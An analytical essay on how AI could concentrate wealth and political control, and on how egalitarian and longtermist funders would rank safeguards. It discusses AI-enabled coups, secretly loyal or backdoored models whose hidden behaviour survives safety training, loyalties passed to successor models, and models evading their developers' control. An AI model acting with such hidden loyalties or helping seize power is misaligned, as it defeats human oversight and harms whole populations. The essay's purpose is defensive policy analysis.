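Even a million powerholders would be only one in every 8,000 people alive today. Once the curve is flat, almost eight billion people could have no vote, no property and no legal protection, and the model would give the same expected value as if all of them had an equal share of control. A relational egalitarian would regard that world as deeply unjust.

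The author would not recommend it either. The model leaves out fairness, the illegitimacy of coups, and the likelihood that people who seize power are worse than average. The author expects these factors to favour spreading power more widely, and so thinks the best overall number is higher than the model's range. That number would also probably be higher if the correct moral view gave diminishing weight to extra resources.

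In the model, powerholders also differ from each other as much as randomly chosen people do, which is unlikely after a coup by colleagues at an AI company. In the extreme case, if 10,000 powerholders formed 100 equal blocs, each made up of people who think alike, they would be no better than 100 independent people, and the expected value would be about 1% instead of 43%. Longtermists therefore have reason to care about who the powerholders are as well as how many there are.

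### How economic inequality could endanger survival

In the moral diversity model, inequality does little harm as long as enough people keep some control. Schmidt and Juijn argue that longtermists should still oppose inequality because it makes existential catastrophe more likely. On their argument, reducing inequality would raise Px in Forethought's formula, whereas adding powerholders in the moral diversity model raises Kx.

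Schmidt and Juijn begin with climate change. Recent studies of rich countries find that greater income inequality goes with higher carbon emissions after controlling for national income. Older studies found the opposite or no clear relation. In poorer countries, greater equality still goes with higher emissions, perhaps because people who escape poverty buy their first cars. In rich countries, inequality may encourage status spending and longer working hours, and may help concentrated business interests block regulation. Schmidt and Juijn doubt that climate change is the greatest existential risk, but they expect it to make other risks worse by causing conflict over water and driving refugees across borders.

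Schmidt and Juijn's argument about institutions comes closest to the worry about AI. They cite evidence that inequality lowers the quality of political and legal institutions and helps elites capture them. Those elites can then secure more wealth and power. Schmidt and Juijn compare good institutions to a strong immune system, which protects against many diseases at once, and a measure against one risk to a flu shot. A government that serves a few industries will probably invest less in things that benefit everyone, such as disaster preparedness.

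Inequality may also weaken the trust that governments need to get people to pay for public goods. One study that Schmidt and Juijn cite found that more equal countries had lower death rates in natural disasters, after taking national income into account. This is some evidence that equal societies cope better with shocks. They acknowledge, however, that surviving an earthquake is very different from preventing a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic.

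Schmidt and Juijn also connect inequality to conflict through political polarisation. In the United States, polarisation in the House of Representatives has closely tracked income inequality, with correlations of up to 0.95 for some periods. Other research suggests that polarisation makes violent conflict more likely, both within and between countries. Conflicts and arms races raise the risk of nuclear war, engineered viruses and the hasty release of dangerous AI. However, two trends that rise over the same decades will correlate even if neither causes the other, and Schmidt and Juijn accept that polarisation may cause some of the inequality, or that something else may cause both.

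A more speculative argument is that equality may encourage people to care about strangers and future generations, since equal societies give more development aid and score better on an index of peacefulness. Schmidt and Juijn suggest that such concern could help a society become wise enough to handle dangerous technology before it arrives. They again note that the causation could run the other way.

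Equality could undermine the argument if it affected economic growth in a way that increased existential risk. Cingano's study for the OECD, which Schmidt and Juijn find the most promising, links a one-point fall in inequality on the 100-point Gini scale to about 0.15% more growth a year, but results from other studies differ. Growth might increase existential risk by speeding up dangerous technology, or reduce it by making societies richer, more cooperative and more willing to pay for safety. Schmidt and Juijn leave this question open.

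Cingano found that the bottom 40% of households falling behind harmed growth, while the very rich getting richer did not. So if AI made a few owners enormously wealthy without lowering anyone else's income, this study would give no reason to expect slower growth.

One objection is that an enlightened elite might protect the future better than voters would, because wealthy donors pay for much of the research on existential risk and rich people may be more patient. Schmidt and Juijn answer that modest reductions in income inequality would leave plenty of large donors, and that waiting a few decades for a good return on one's own investments is very different from caring about people thousands of years from now. Oil, gas and weapons companies are well organised to influence governments, and their interests are mostly short-term. A society that gave up its power to check an elite, hoping the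 elite would be far-sighted, might also be unable to reverse the decision.

The evidence suggests that inequality probably raises existential risk, but it doesn't show by how much. Each path has several uncertain steps, such as from inequality to polarisation, then to conflict, and then to catastrophe. Schmidt and Juijn studied small changes in income inequality within rich countries, not ownership of AI. They did not ask whether reducing inequality is the most effective way to help the long-run future, so a longtermist who accepted their whole argument could still reasonably fund something else. Their account of elite capture plausibly applies to AI companies, but inequality's effects on trust and social norms would probably take decades, which is too slow if the decisive developments in AI come sooner.

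### Whether concentrated control could turn out well

Some people doubt that longtermists should fear a single ruler. Forethought was surprised by how many readers of its drafts thought even a global dictator would have a good chance of producing a mostly great future. They expected the dictator to discover and pursue what is truly valuable, with help from AI systems far wiser than any human adviser.

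Forethought replies that rulers might not want that kind of advice. Politicians generally choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice. If there is an objective moral truth, it may strike most people as strange, so a ruler who learned it might refuse to act on it. If there isn't one, people have little reason to reach the same conclusions, and the ruler's considered values would probably differ from anyone else's.

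A more economic argument is that extreme wealth makes people generous. A ruler with millions of times today's resources would soon run out of useful things to buy for himself, so even a weak wish to do good could determine how he spent nearly everything. But some selfish desires have no natural limit, such as wanting to own more galaxies or have more shrines to oneself. Current evidence also supports this hope only weakly. Forethought estimates that billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year at a 5% return on their wealth, and that they give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that income.

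Seth Herd defends a psychological version of the optimistic view in *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?*, a 2026 debate with a writer who goes by cousin_it. Herd argues that "secure power probably purifies". He thinks past rulers behaved badly largely because they had rivals and could lose everything. A ruler whose obedient AI made him completely safe would have no such fear, and he could help other people while sacrificing almost nothing. Since Herd thinks most people wish others more good than ill, he expects such a ruler to become better over time.

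In reply, cousin_it points out that subjects have usually fared worse when rulers were less accountable to them. Leopold II of Belgium treated Belgians well and the Congolese horribly at the same time, so the difference lay in how much power he had over each group. Herd can answer that Leopold wanted rubber, which an AI-supported ruler would not need anyone's labour to get. But cousin_it adds that the early United States had little need of Native Americans' labour either, and that did not protect them. A ruler with no use for his subjects might create other beings he liked better, or impose his religion or ideology on everyone.

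A commenter on Herd's longer essay, *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), thought he had set the standard for evil too high, because people who aren't sadists can still do terrible things if they are willing to hurt others for a small gain. Herd answered that there would be no profit left to gain, because the ruler's AI could outproduce everyone. His answer addresses exploitation for wealth, but not a desire for obedience or admiration, which a ruler can get only from other people. In the debate, Herd agreed that a need for social approval could still be a problem, though he thought the easiest way to win approval would be to make people's lives better.

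Another commenter doubted that comfort leads to moral growth. People often improve because something forces them to, and a ruler who could have any amusement might never accept the discomfort of changing his mind. Both sides are speculating, since nobody has ever held power as secure as Herd describes.

Herd accepts a single ruler mainly because he fears the alternative more. He argues that if many people had AI systems that could invent new weapons, one of them would eventually use such a weapon. cousin_it expects defences to improve along with the weapons, so that police drones could shoot down assassination drones and other people's AI could cure engineered viruses. In Forethought's model, a similar danger from destroyers lowers the best number of powerholders, but not to one. If destroyers, bodhisattvas and rivals each made up 1 in 10,000 people, the expected value would still be highest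 with about 5,500 powerholders, because a single random person would almost certainly not be a bodhisattva.

Herd and Forethought also measure success differently. Herd mostly considers whether people would have good lives under the ruler, while Forethought considers how much of the best possible future humanity would achieve. If a ruler made everyone on Earth rich and happy but left the rest of the universe unused, Herd might count that as a success, while a longtermist who thinks value keeps growing with resources might count it as losing nearly all possible value. A longtermist who thinks a happy, peaceful world is already close to the best possible could accept such a ruler, as long as he stayed benevolent.

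Handing over power would be a serious gamble even on Herd's own estimates. He puts the chance of a truly horrible outcome at 1–10% under the people most likely to gain control. At 10%, the expected value would be negative if the horrible outcome were more than nine times as bad as the good one was good. At 1%, it would have to be more than 99 times as bad. Longtermists who think there is a limit to how good a future can be, but none to how much suffering it can contain, could believe the horrible outcome would be far worse than that.

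## Checking what must be true of AI

Egalitarians and longtermists rely on different predictions about AI. The egalitarian reason for preventing concentration of power holds only if AI opens large gaps between people that last for decades, while the longtermist reason holds only if a very small group takes control and keeps it more or less forever.

The gaps could easily open without any such takeover. Suppose AI makes shareholders in rich countries several times wealthier, poor countries stop catching up, and reforms take fifty years to close most of the gap. Egalitarians would have been right to worry, since two generations would have lived with the result. But if elections kept working and tens of millions of people kept some control, there would be almost no loss under the moral diversity model.

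A small group could also take permanent control and give everyone the same comfortable income. Longtermists fear this outcome, and relational egalitarians would object to it too, but telic egalitarians and prioritarians would find little wrong with it.

### Three routes to concentrated power

80,000 Hours describes three ways in which AI could concentrate power, and worries most about combinations of them.

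| Route | Does it produce wealth gaps? | Does it produce political control? |
|---|---|---|
| Power grabs | Only if the new rulers enrich themselves | Yes, directly |
| Economic forces | Yes, directly | Only if owners use their wealth to influence or bypass governments |
| Interference with what people can know | Not by itself | Not by itself, but it weakens resistance to the other two |

A power grab is a seizure of an existing institution, such as a government. It can require very few people. In 1967, 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey, and in 1981, 10 soldiers carried out a coup in Ghana. Small groups win when everyone else fails to coordinate against them. But coups almost never happen in mature democracies, where plotters would need many more people to cooperate.

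Military AI systems could do the work of those people. A head of state might have them trained to obey him rather than the law, a company might give them secret loyalties, or a foreign power might hack them. 80,000 Hours also considers a group with AI systems so far ahead that the group can persuade others to hand over power, or build an army in secret. Even then, a group that took over one government would not control the world.

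AI could concentrate power through the economy. 80,000 Hours estimates that about half of world output, or roughly $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour, so a company with a monopoly on AI that replaced most workers could earn trillions. Governments currently have a selfish reason to keep people healthy and educated, because they then produce more and pay more tax. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, that reason would disappear, and elections could matter much less even if they continued.

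*By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* makes a similar argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any work a person can. It adds that the main worry is society having less reason to care about humans at all, rather than inequality between people. So someone could fear the economic route without being especially egalitarian.

A group could gain power by interfering with what people can know, for example by keeping AI capabilities secret, supplying AI advisers biased towards the company that built them, or aiming persuasion campaigns at individual politicians. 80,000 Hours considers this the least studied route and doubts that it would lead to extreme concentration of power on its own. Its example is an invented AI company whose systems advise the American government. When the president proposes to block the company's merger, economic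 models built on its systems predict a collapse, and the proposal fails.

Power could also stay spread out. AI might never become good enough at persuasion or research to give anyone a decisive advantage, and people who hold power today will fight to keep it. Would-be dictators might hesitate to use AI systems that could turn on them. These possibilities don't affect the two premises equally. If AI turned out to be bad at improving itself, no developer would be likely to get far ahead, but cheap automation could still push down wages. If governments taxed the profits from AI and distributed them, wages would matter less, but someone could still hack the army's systems.

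### How a regime could outlast its usual ends

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, list what has made institutions unstable in the past: foreign intervention, ageing and death, rebellion from within, and technological or social changes that favour new values. AI could make several of these less of a threat to a regime.

- Strikes work because rulers need workers. If AI systems ran the farms, ports and power stations, people would have no labour to withhold. This requires nearly complete automation, since even a few hundred irreplaceable technicians could still strike.
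- A revolt has a better chance if soldiers refuse to shoot. Robots trained to obey the ruler would not refuse.
- A ruler's death often changes a regime. AI systems running the government could go on pursuing his aims after he died.
- Outside rivals can invade a country or support its opposition. A regime that controlled the whole world would have none. 80,000 Hours adds that even with several powers left, AI might let states make permanently binding commitments, and one state could use threats to make the others recognise its regime forever.

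Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, are less pessimistic about revolt. They point out that people can have power because they can destroy things, not only because others need their work, and that AI may spread the ability to destroy. They think a system could be designed to leave ordinary people enough power to demand a say, and they compare this to going to the gym once work no longer keeps people fit. Longtermists might find this remedy alarming, because widespread power to destroy is their main reason for wanting fewer powerholders.

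A regime can be stable enough to worry egalitarians without being close to permanent. If it has a 1% chance of ending each year, it has an 82% chance of lasting twenty years, but only about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand. For an even chance of lasting a million years, its yearly chance of ending would have to average less than one in 1.4 million. To make a regime that durable, AI would have to block nearly every way it could end, including ways nobody has thought of.

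These figures assume that a regime faces the same risk of falling every year, but it might become more secure as it eliminated its enemies. A regime that fell could also leave permanent damage. So the calculation shows how much more the longtermist premise requires, but doesn't refute that premise.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A company or country might also come to dominate without attacking anyone. Suppose it produces 1% of world output, which is about $1.1 trillion a year, and doubles its output every year while the rest of the world grows by 5%. Its output relative to everyone else's starts at 1/99 and grows by a factor of 2/1.05 each year. It produces 99% of world output when

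(1/99) × (2/1.05)^t = 99

which gives t = 14.3 years. Everything depends on keeping its monopoly on the technology for that long. The table shows its share if the monopoly ended earlier and everyone else then began to grow just as fast.

| Years of monopoly | Final share of world output |
|---|---|
| 3 | 7% |
| 5 | 20% |
| 7 | 48% |
| 10 | 86% |
| 14 | 99% |

The holder of a five-year monopoly would gain an enormous fortune and become the size of a major power, but still couldn't ignore everyone else. An egalitarian might find that alarming enough, while a longtermist would worry much more about a fourteen-year monopoly.

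Even in the full example, the rest of the world's output doubles. If its population stayed the same and shared this growth evenly, each person would be twice as well off materially. Prioritarians could welcome that, even though the actor would be producing about a hundred times as much as everyone else combined. Prioritarians would have much less to welcome if the growth went only to the richest people in the rest of the world.

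Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines whether anything like this could happen. Countries have recently doubled their output about every thirty years. If AI and robots could do all the work, a country could spend its output on building more of them, which would produce more output, and growth might keep speeding up. Forethought notes that most economists don't expect a significant acceleration.

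Its simplest model sets a country's output at time t to Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is its starting output and k is a constant. Larger economies grow faster in this model, so leads widen. For example, if k is 0.01 and two countries start at 2 and 1, they reach 10 and about 1.7 after forty years, and 100 and about 2 after forty-nine. The formula soon gives infinite output, so it can only describe a limited period.

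The model leaves out trade. If everyone has the technology, countries that trade with each other grow like one large economy, so a single country needs more than half of world output to outgrow the others. The United States has about a quarter. Forethought thinks the United States could pass half by leading in AI, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. The actor in the 1% example doesn't need to start with half, because it alone has the technology.

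Forethought's strongest objection is that other countries would copy the technology. For example, American AI systems could tell German workers how to build robots in German factories. Both sides would gain a great deal, but Germany would then have the robots and much of the knowledge of how to make them. To prevent such deals, the American government would have to stop its companies from making very profitable sales. Forethought concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to block the spread of technology. It suggests that a group that had seized the government in a coup might make that effort, in which case the group would gain political control before wealth.

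A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* at LessWrong, an online forum, expects secrets to be easier to keep. If AI systems did all the research, no human would know anything worth leaking, and a human spy could not get a job in a company made up of AI systems. The commenter thinks even a small nation could outgrow the rest if it had a lead of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

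Expanding into space could make a country's lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that controlled the solar system could have vastly more energy than any that didn't. But Forethought thinks space would mostly help a country that was already dominant, unless a slight lead were enough to claim nearly everything.

### Whether owners will get nearly all the income

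The egalitarian premise can hold even if no one outgrows the world. Trammell and Patel argue that once AI and robots can replace workers completely, nearly all income will go to the owners of capital, such as machines, buildings and software. In developed countries, capital owners have historically received between 20% and 40% of income, and workers the rest.

Capital ownership is much more unequal than income. On the Gini scale, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means one person has everything, Trammell and Patel put American income at 0.42 before redistribution, wealth at 0.75 and publicly traded shares at well over 0.9. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If all income came from capital, Trammell and Patel think income inequality could reach about 0.95, and then keep rising because the rich save more and get better returns. Poor countries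 would also lose their main way of catching up, importing machines and know-how that make their workers more productive.

All this depends on a disputed assumption about how easily capital can replace labour, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines and firms respond by using 20% more machines per worker, the elasticity is about 2. Accumulating capital raises capital's share of income if the elasticity is above 1 and lowers it if the elasticity is below 1, when extra hammers are of little use without extra hands. Trammell and Patel accept the usual view that the elasticity has been below 1, citing a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, but they expect AI to raise it above 1.

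Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, finds that plausible but denies that owners would therefore get nearly everything. Capital's share could rise to 60% or 70% and stop there. For it to approach 100%, either machines would have to be perfect substitutes for people in every task, or capital would have to grow without limit. Capital can grow without limit only if machines keep earning enough to cover their depreciation and persuade people to save, however many machines already exist. Albrecht adds that rapid progress makes this harder because last year's machines become obsolete.

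In *Dos Capital*, Zvi complains that people in these debates often leave their key assumptions unstated. The main assumption here concerns whether human labour will remain a bottleneck for anything. Nobody can settle that with past data, because no economy has had machines that could do everything.

Egalitarians have reason to worry even without the extreme outcome. If capital's share of income doubled to 70%, most income would go to owners of capital, and many people own almost none. Workers would not necessarily become poorer, though. In the standard model with an elasticity of substitution of 1.5, a hundredfold increase in capital per worker raises capital's share from a third to 70%, while wages rise almost fivefold. A telic egalitarian would still regret the wider gap, though a prioritarian might consider the outcome better overall. However, the model holds technology fixed, and AI could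 lower wages if it made people's skills worthless.

Trammell and Patel also say that redistribution should become easier as long as democracy lasts, because governments would no longer have to let people keep high incomes to encourage hard work. How long the gap lasted would then depend partly on who held political control and on whether countries could stop owners from moving their capital abroad.

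### Who can use the strongest systems

A monopoly on AI is more likely if only a few people can use the best systems. 80,000 Hours notes that companies already use some models without releasing them, and that developing a leading model is very expensive. Training xAI's Grok 4 cost $480 million, by one estimate. 80,000 Hours also expects access to become more restricted as models become more dangerous. Restricting access may be the right way to prevent misuse, but it would leave a few executives or officials with abilities that nobody else has.

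However, AI companies have found it hard to stop others from copying their methods. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a comparable open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Forethought says that DeepSeek copied and improved on American training techniques, and that OpenAI's announcement alone made systems like o1 much easier to reproduce. Rivals can also train their own models on the outputs of any model a company sells access to.

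Whether such a short lag prevents concentration depends on how fast output is growing. If two actors follow the same path six months apart and output doubles every year, the leader is always about 1.4 times as large as the follower. If output doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as large. A lag that is harmless today could therefore be decisive if AI systems began to improve themselves very quickly, the situation longtermists fear most.

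Competition also affects who gets the money. If several companies sell similar AI systems, Forethought expects them to undercut each other, so their customers might keep most of the gains. A single seller could charge monopoly prices and keep most of the gains. Falling prices are therefore evidence against the largest wealth gaps. They are weaker evidence about control, because a company can sell a good model cheaply while keeping a better one for itself, and can cut off any customer. Open-weight models give people more independence, provided they have the computers to run them.

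### What the 272 experts judged

The largest recent survey on the subject is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries. The researchers ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. After each of the first two rounds, the researchers showed participants the others' ratings and reasons and let them revise their answers.

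The experts rated 24 risks, but each rated the severity only of those they knew about. For each risk they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each was by 2030. The results for power centralization were:

- an average severity of 3.47 out of 5, the fourth highest, though the top three were all at 3.49
- an 18.0% chance of catastrophic harm if nobody made additional efforts to reduce the risk, with a 95% interval from 12.1% to 24.8%
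- an 11% chance if governments and organisations took pragmatic, cost-effective measures
- 23.5% of all the experts naming it among their top three concerns, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

These figures show that many informed people take the problem seriously, but the interval measures uncertainty about the panel's average, not how far that average might be from the truth. The researchers warn that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

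A funder cannot learn from the study whether either premise is true, because its power centralization category also covers unequal benefits. The study has a separate category for inequality and unemployment, with an 11% chance of catastrophe even after pragmatic measures, so the egalitarian's concern falls under two categories.

The definition of catastrophe makes this worse. An outcome could count as catastrophic by killing more than a million people, costing more than $100 billion, or bringing global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in. A loss of $100 billion is less than a thousandth of annual world output. A longtermist would consider permanent authoritarian rule incomparably worse than that loss, but an expert could assign the same 18% with either outcome in mind.

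The five-year horizon is too short to test either premise. An expert who expected AI to hold down wages for thirty years might have predicted little harm by 2030, and one who feared a permanent dictatorship in 2040 could have given a probability close to zero.

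## Scoring interventions that neither view opposes

Egalitarians and longtermists can each rank a grant high, medium or low against other uses of the same money. A high rank means the grant would be among the best available by their standards. A medium rank means it would be clearly worthwhile but behind the leading options. A low rank means they would approve of it but rarely fund it. These rankings are judgements, because nobody has measured how much these interventions reduce concentration of power.

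A hypothetical example shows why the ranks can differ so much. Suppose a $1 million grant lowers the chance of a coup in the United States by one in a million, and the coup would put 340 million people under a dictator for twenty years. The grant would prevent an expected 6,800 person-years of subjection. A relational egalitarian might compare it with a campaign that protects 2,000 workers from arbitrary dismissal for five years. That would prevent 10,000 person-years of a milder subjection, so neither option is obviously better.

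A longtermist would also count the possibility that the dictatorship never ended. If one in a hundred such coups led to a regime that lasted a million years, and the population stayed the same, the grant would prevent a further 3.4 million person-years of subjection, 500 times as many. A prioritarian would first want to know how badly off the dictator's subjects would be.

### Safeguards against seizures of power

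80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* recommends several safeguards, drawing largely on *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Coups have usually needed many people to cooperate, and some refuse. The safeguards are meant to preserve that obstacle when AI systems do the work instead.

One approach is to audit models for secret loyalties. Auditors can examine how a company trained a model, study its internal workings, and test it in situations where a secretly loyal system would probably act for its master. This could be hard. Researchers at Anthropic trained models that behaved normally until a hidden trigger appeared, and the hidden behaviour survived standard safety training. A company therefore can't assume that such training would remove a secret loyalty.

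Audits are probably most useful early. 80,000 Hours warns that a secretly loyal model could pass its loyalty on to later models it helps build, until one of them runs part of an army. If one company got far ahead, outsiders might also lack AI systems good enough to find what it had hidden.

Longtermists should rank these audits high. The audits protect against a coup that might come without warning, and they make it harder for AI systems to tamper with each other's goals, which reduces the risk of an AI takeover. Relational egalitarians would rank them in the middle, because a secret loyalty would be a clear case of unchecked power but is only a possibility, while many people are certainly being dominated now. Prioritarians would rank them low because the audits do nothing directly for people who are badly off.

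Companies could also train AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups. A company writes a model specification, a document describing how its models should behave, and trains the models to follow it. Testers then try to find requests that would get a model to help someone seize power illegally. If the training works, refusals by AI systems could help prevent coups, as they do now when soldiers won't fire on a crowd or officials won't sign an unlawful order.

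An AI system that obeyed whatever the law is would also serve a dictator who had already rewritten the law. In countries without free and fair elections, this safeguard might protect the existing government. A relational egalitarian would therefore give it a medium rank. Longtermists would rank it high because it could block many plots, including ones nobody has thought of. Its main weakness is that people with enough authority inside a company or government could remove it when it became inconvenient.

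One reason for security inside AI companies is that a company may keep a "helpful-only" version of a model that follows any instruction, even if every model it releases refuses to help with a coup. 80,000 Hours recommends restricting access to such models and closely monitoring how staff use AI systems. A company could also require several people to approve any change to a model, so that no engineer could add a secret loyalty alone.

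Longtermists would rank this security high, since the audits and the training are of little use if someone can alter a model afterwards. Relational egalitarians would rank it low, because it limits rogue employees and foreign spies but leaves the chief executive as powerful as before. It also makes a leading company's methods harder to copy, which could help that company stay ahead.

Safeguards on military AI systems, which could carry out a coup by force, include training AI weapons not to attack civilians and requiring several independent people to authorise extreme actions. Suppose an order to send armed drones into the capital needs three officials' approval, and each has a 20% chance of approving it unlawfully. If they decide independently, the chance that all three approve is 0.8%. If the president picked all three for their loyalty, they would tend to agree, and the chance could be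 20% or more. The safeguard therefore depends heavily on who appoints the officials and who can dismiss them.

Relational egalitarians and longtermists would both rank military safeguards high. A rule against attacking civilians protects protesters and minorities from their own government, whether or not anyone is planning a coup. Prioritarians have more reason to support these safeguards than to support the other interventions, because AI weapons may spread to poor countries with weak institutions, where the victims of a coup or massacre would be among the worst off. But they would probably rank the safeguards medium, since their money could help the same people more directly.

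### Sharing out wealth and access

Governments could tax AI owners' profits or wealth and pay out the proceeds. Suppose AI companies made $1 trillion a year in profit and governments took half. Splitting the $500 billion among the 800 million people who live on less than $3 a day would give each of them $625 a year, more than half of what someone on exactly $3 a day lives on in a year. If the United States collected the tax and paid it only to Americans, each would get about $1,470 and the world's poorest people would get nothing.

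A prioritarian could rank a campaign for the worldwide version very high. If $1 million gave the campaign even a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, it would move an expected $50 million a year to people in extreme poverty. The national version is much more likely to happen, because governments answer to their own voters, but it would deserve a medium rank at best unless many people in that country had lost their livelihoods.

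A public wealth fund would own shares in AI companies and distribute the income. If it owned a tenth of the companies in the same example, it would receive up to $100 billion a year, or about $290 for each American. Relational egalitarians would care who voted the fund's shares, because if the head of government did, the fund would spread income while concentrating control of AI. The fund would spread both income and control if citizens held the shares themselves or elected the people who voted them.

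Longtermists would rank most taxes and dividends low. After paying a 50% tax, the owners in the example would still have $500 billion a year and decide what the most capable AI systems did. In the terms of Forethought's moral diversity model, a cash payment would hardly make its recipient a powerholder. Owning voting shares might, so a longtermist could reasonably give a medium rank to a plan that spread ownership very widely.

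Collective bargaining gives people a say over the terms on which AI companies use their work. Writers, programmers and artists could agree to license their data together, or to withhold it. If a million writers refused together, an AI company might be left without good training data, whereas one writer's refusal would have almost no effect. A union could also bargain over which tasks an employer automates and what happens to the people who did them.

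Relational egalitarians would rank collective bargaining high, since it makes employers and AI companies justify their decisions to the people affected. Prioritarians would rank it in the middle, because it could help badly paid workers who label data in poor countries, but someone with no job and no data to sell has nothing to bargain with. Longtermists would rank it low because its power comes from AI companies needing human work, and that need might disappear just before the period they worry about. They would value a union more if it used its strength now to win permanent rights, such as seats on a company's board.

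Funders could also pay for AI access in poor countries, such as cheap subscriptions, models that work well in local languages, or medical advice for clinics without a doctor. Prioritarians would rank this high if it reached the poorest people, though many of them lack reliable electricity, and cash might still help them more. Relational egalitarians would rank it medium, because users would depend on a foreign company that could cut off the service at any time.

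80,000 Hours also recommends wider access to AI, but mainly to prevent any single actor from having much more capable systems than everyone else. It suggests building data centres in democracies outside the United States, and sharing models that are too dangerous to release with several trusted bodies, such as Congress and auditors. A longtermist might rank these measures high, but a data centre in a rich European democracy would do little for the worst off. Funding a medical chatbot in a poor country would also widen access to AI, but it is a separate grant that benefits different people and would do little to prevent a coup.

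### Making AI companies easier to check

Some interventions make it easier for outsiders to learn what AI companies are doing and to object. These could appeal to egalitarians who dislike unaccountable bosses and to longtermists who fear secret plots. Recent American laws and promises show how much such interventions do in practice.

If companies publish their model specifications, anyone can read whose instructions a model is supposed to put first and test whether the released version behaves that way. Relational egalitarians would value this because it lets people demand reasons for rules that affect them. Longtermists would value it because testing could reveal a model that would obey a chief executive over the law. But a secretly loyal model would pass the same tests, and the company might use a different version internally. Both views would give publication a medium rank, and prioritarians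 would give it a low one.

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent safety audits of AI developers. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the law, SB 315, covers developers who train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. From 2028, those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The company has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

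These audits would not necessarily detect preparations for a coup. SB 315 defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. In that incident the model must have done one of the following:

- given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
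- evaded the control of its developer or user.

If plotters directed their AI systems closely, there would be plenty of human oversight, and a quick coup might injure fewer than 50 people. A secretly loyal model might count as evading its user's control, but only if it caused enough injury or damage. Losing wages or political rights does not count as injury or property damage. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the governor's signature, also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity. An auditor would therefore have little reason to ask what a president could do with a company's models.

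The engrossed text does require a framework to cover security against insiders who change or copy a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. This could make a secret loyalty harder to install. But the requirement refers to unauthorised changes, and a chief executive could presumably authorise his own. The auditors mostly check whether a company has followed its stated procedures, not whether its model has hidden aims. Longtermists would therefore give these audits a medium rank, below the high rank they give to audits for secret loyalties.

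SB 315 also protects whistleblowers, but its new protections apply only to employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law without retaliation. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the response, and share reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those a report accuses. An engineer on a military contract who noticed a secret loyalty might not be covered unless another whistleblower law applied. Plots need secrecy, so longtermists have good reason to want wider protection. Relational egalitarians would also like workers to be able to speak against their employers safely.

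New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also regulates developers of the most advanced models. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, notes that the New York act does not require independent audits and has no whistleblower provisions. It would therefore give less protection than the Illinois law against a plot by a company's own leaders.

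The penalties in Illinois are also small. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, these maximums are 0.2% and 0.6% of that revenue, and for the largest developers they would be trivial. They would hardly deter someone on the verge of controlling a government.

In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the companies promise to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord doesn't name a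 common auditor or set a single testing method. These four layers of oversight concern cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that gain access to systems in unintended ways. None of them limits what a government may do with AI or directly gives workers or poor people anything.

Competition law has a broader effect because it can reduce both private wealth and control of AI. Regulators can block mergers, break up a dominant company, or make it serve rivals and customers on fair terms. More competition would lower prices, which prioritarians would welcome, though many of the customers who benefit would be large companies with rich owners. Relational egalitarians would value people's ability to leave a provider that treated them badly.

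For longtermists, ordinary competition enforcement helps mainly by keeping every company too weak to ignore courts and governments. If the heads of AI companies became the only powerholders, the number of companies would hardly matter. In the moral diversity model, where bodhisattvas and rivals are each 1 in 10,000 people, going from one powerholder to four would raise the expected value of the future only from 0.01% to 0.04% of the maximum. Competition might also push companies to neglect safety, which is part of the argument for a centralised AI project. All three views would probably rank ordinary competition enforcement as medium.

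### Comparing the ranks

The table shows how each intervention scores if it works roughly as intended, if dividends and AI access reach the world's poor, and if audits and whistleblower protection have about the same scope as in Illinois.

| Intervention | Concentration it reduces | Prioritarian | Relational egalitarian | Longtermist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits for secret loyalties | Political control, control of AI | Low | Medium | High |
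| Training AI to obey the law and refuse coups | Political control | Low | Medium | High |
| Security inside AI companies | Control of AI | Low | Low | High |
| Safeguards on military AI | Political control | Medium | High | High |
| Capital taxes, wealth funds and dividends | Wealth | High | Medium | Low |
| Collective bargaining over data and labour | Wealth, some control of AI | Medium | High | Low |
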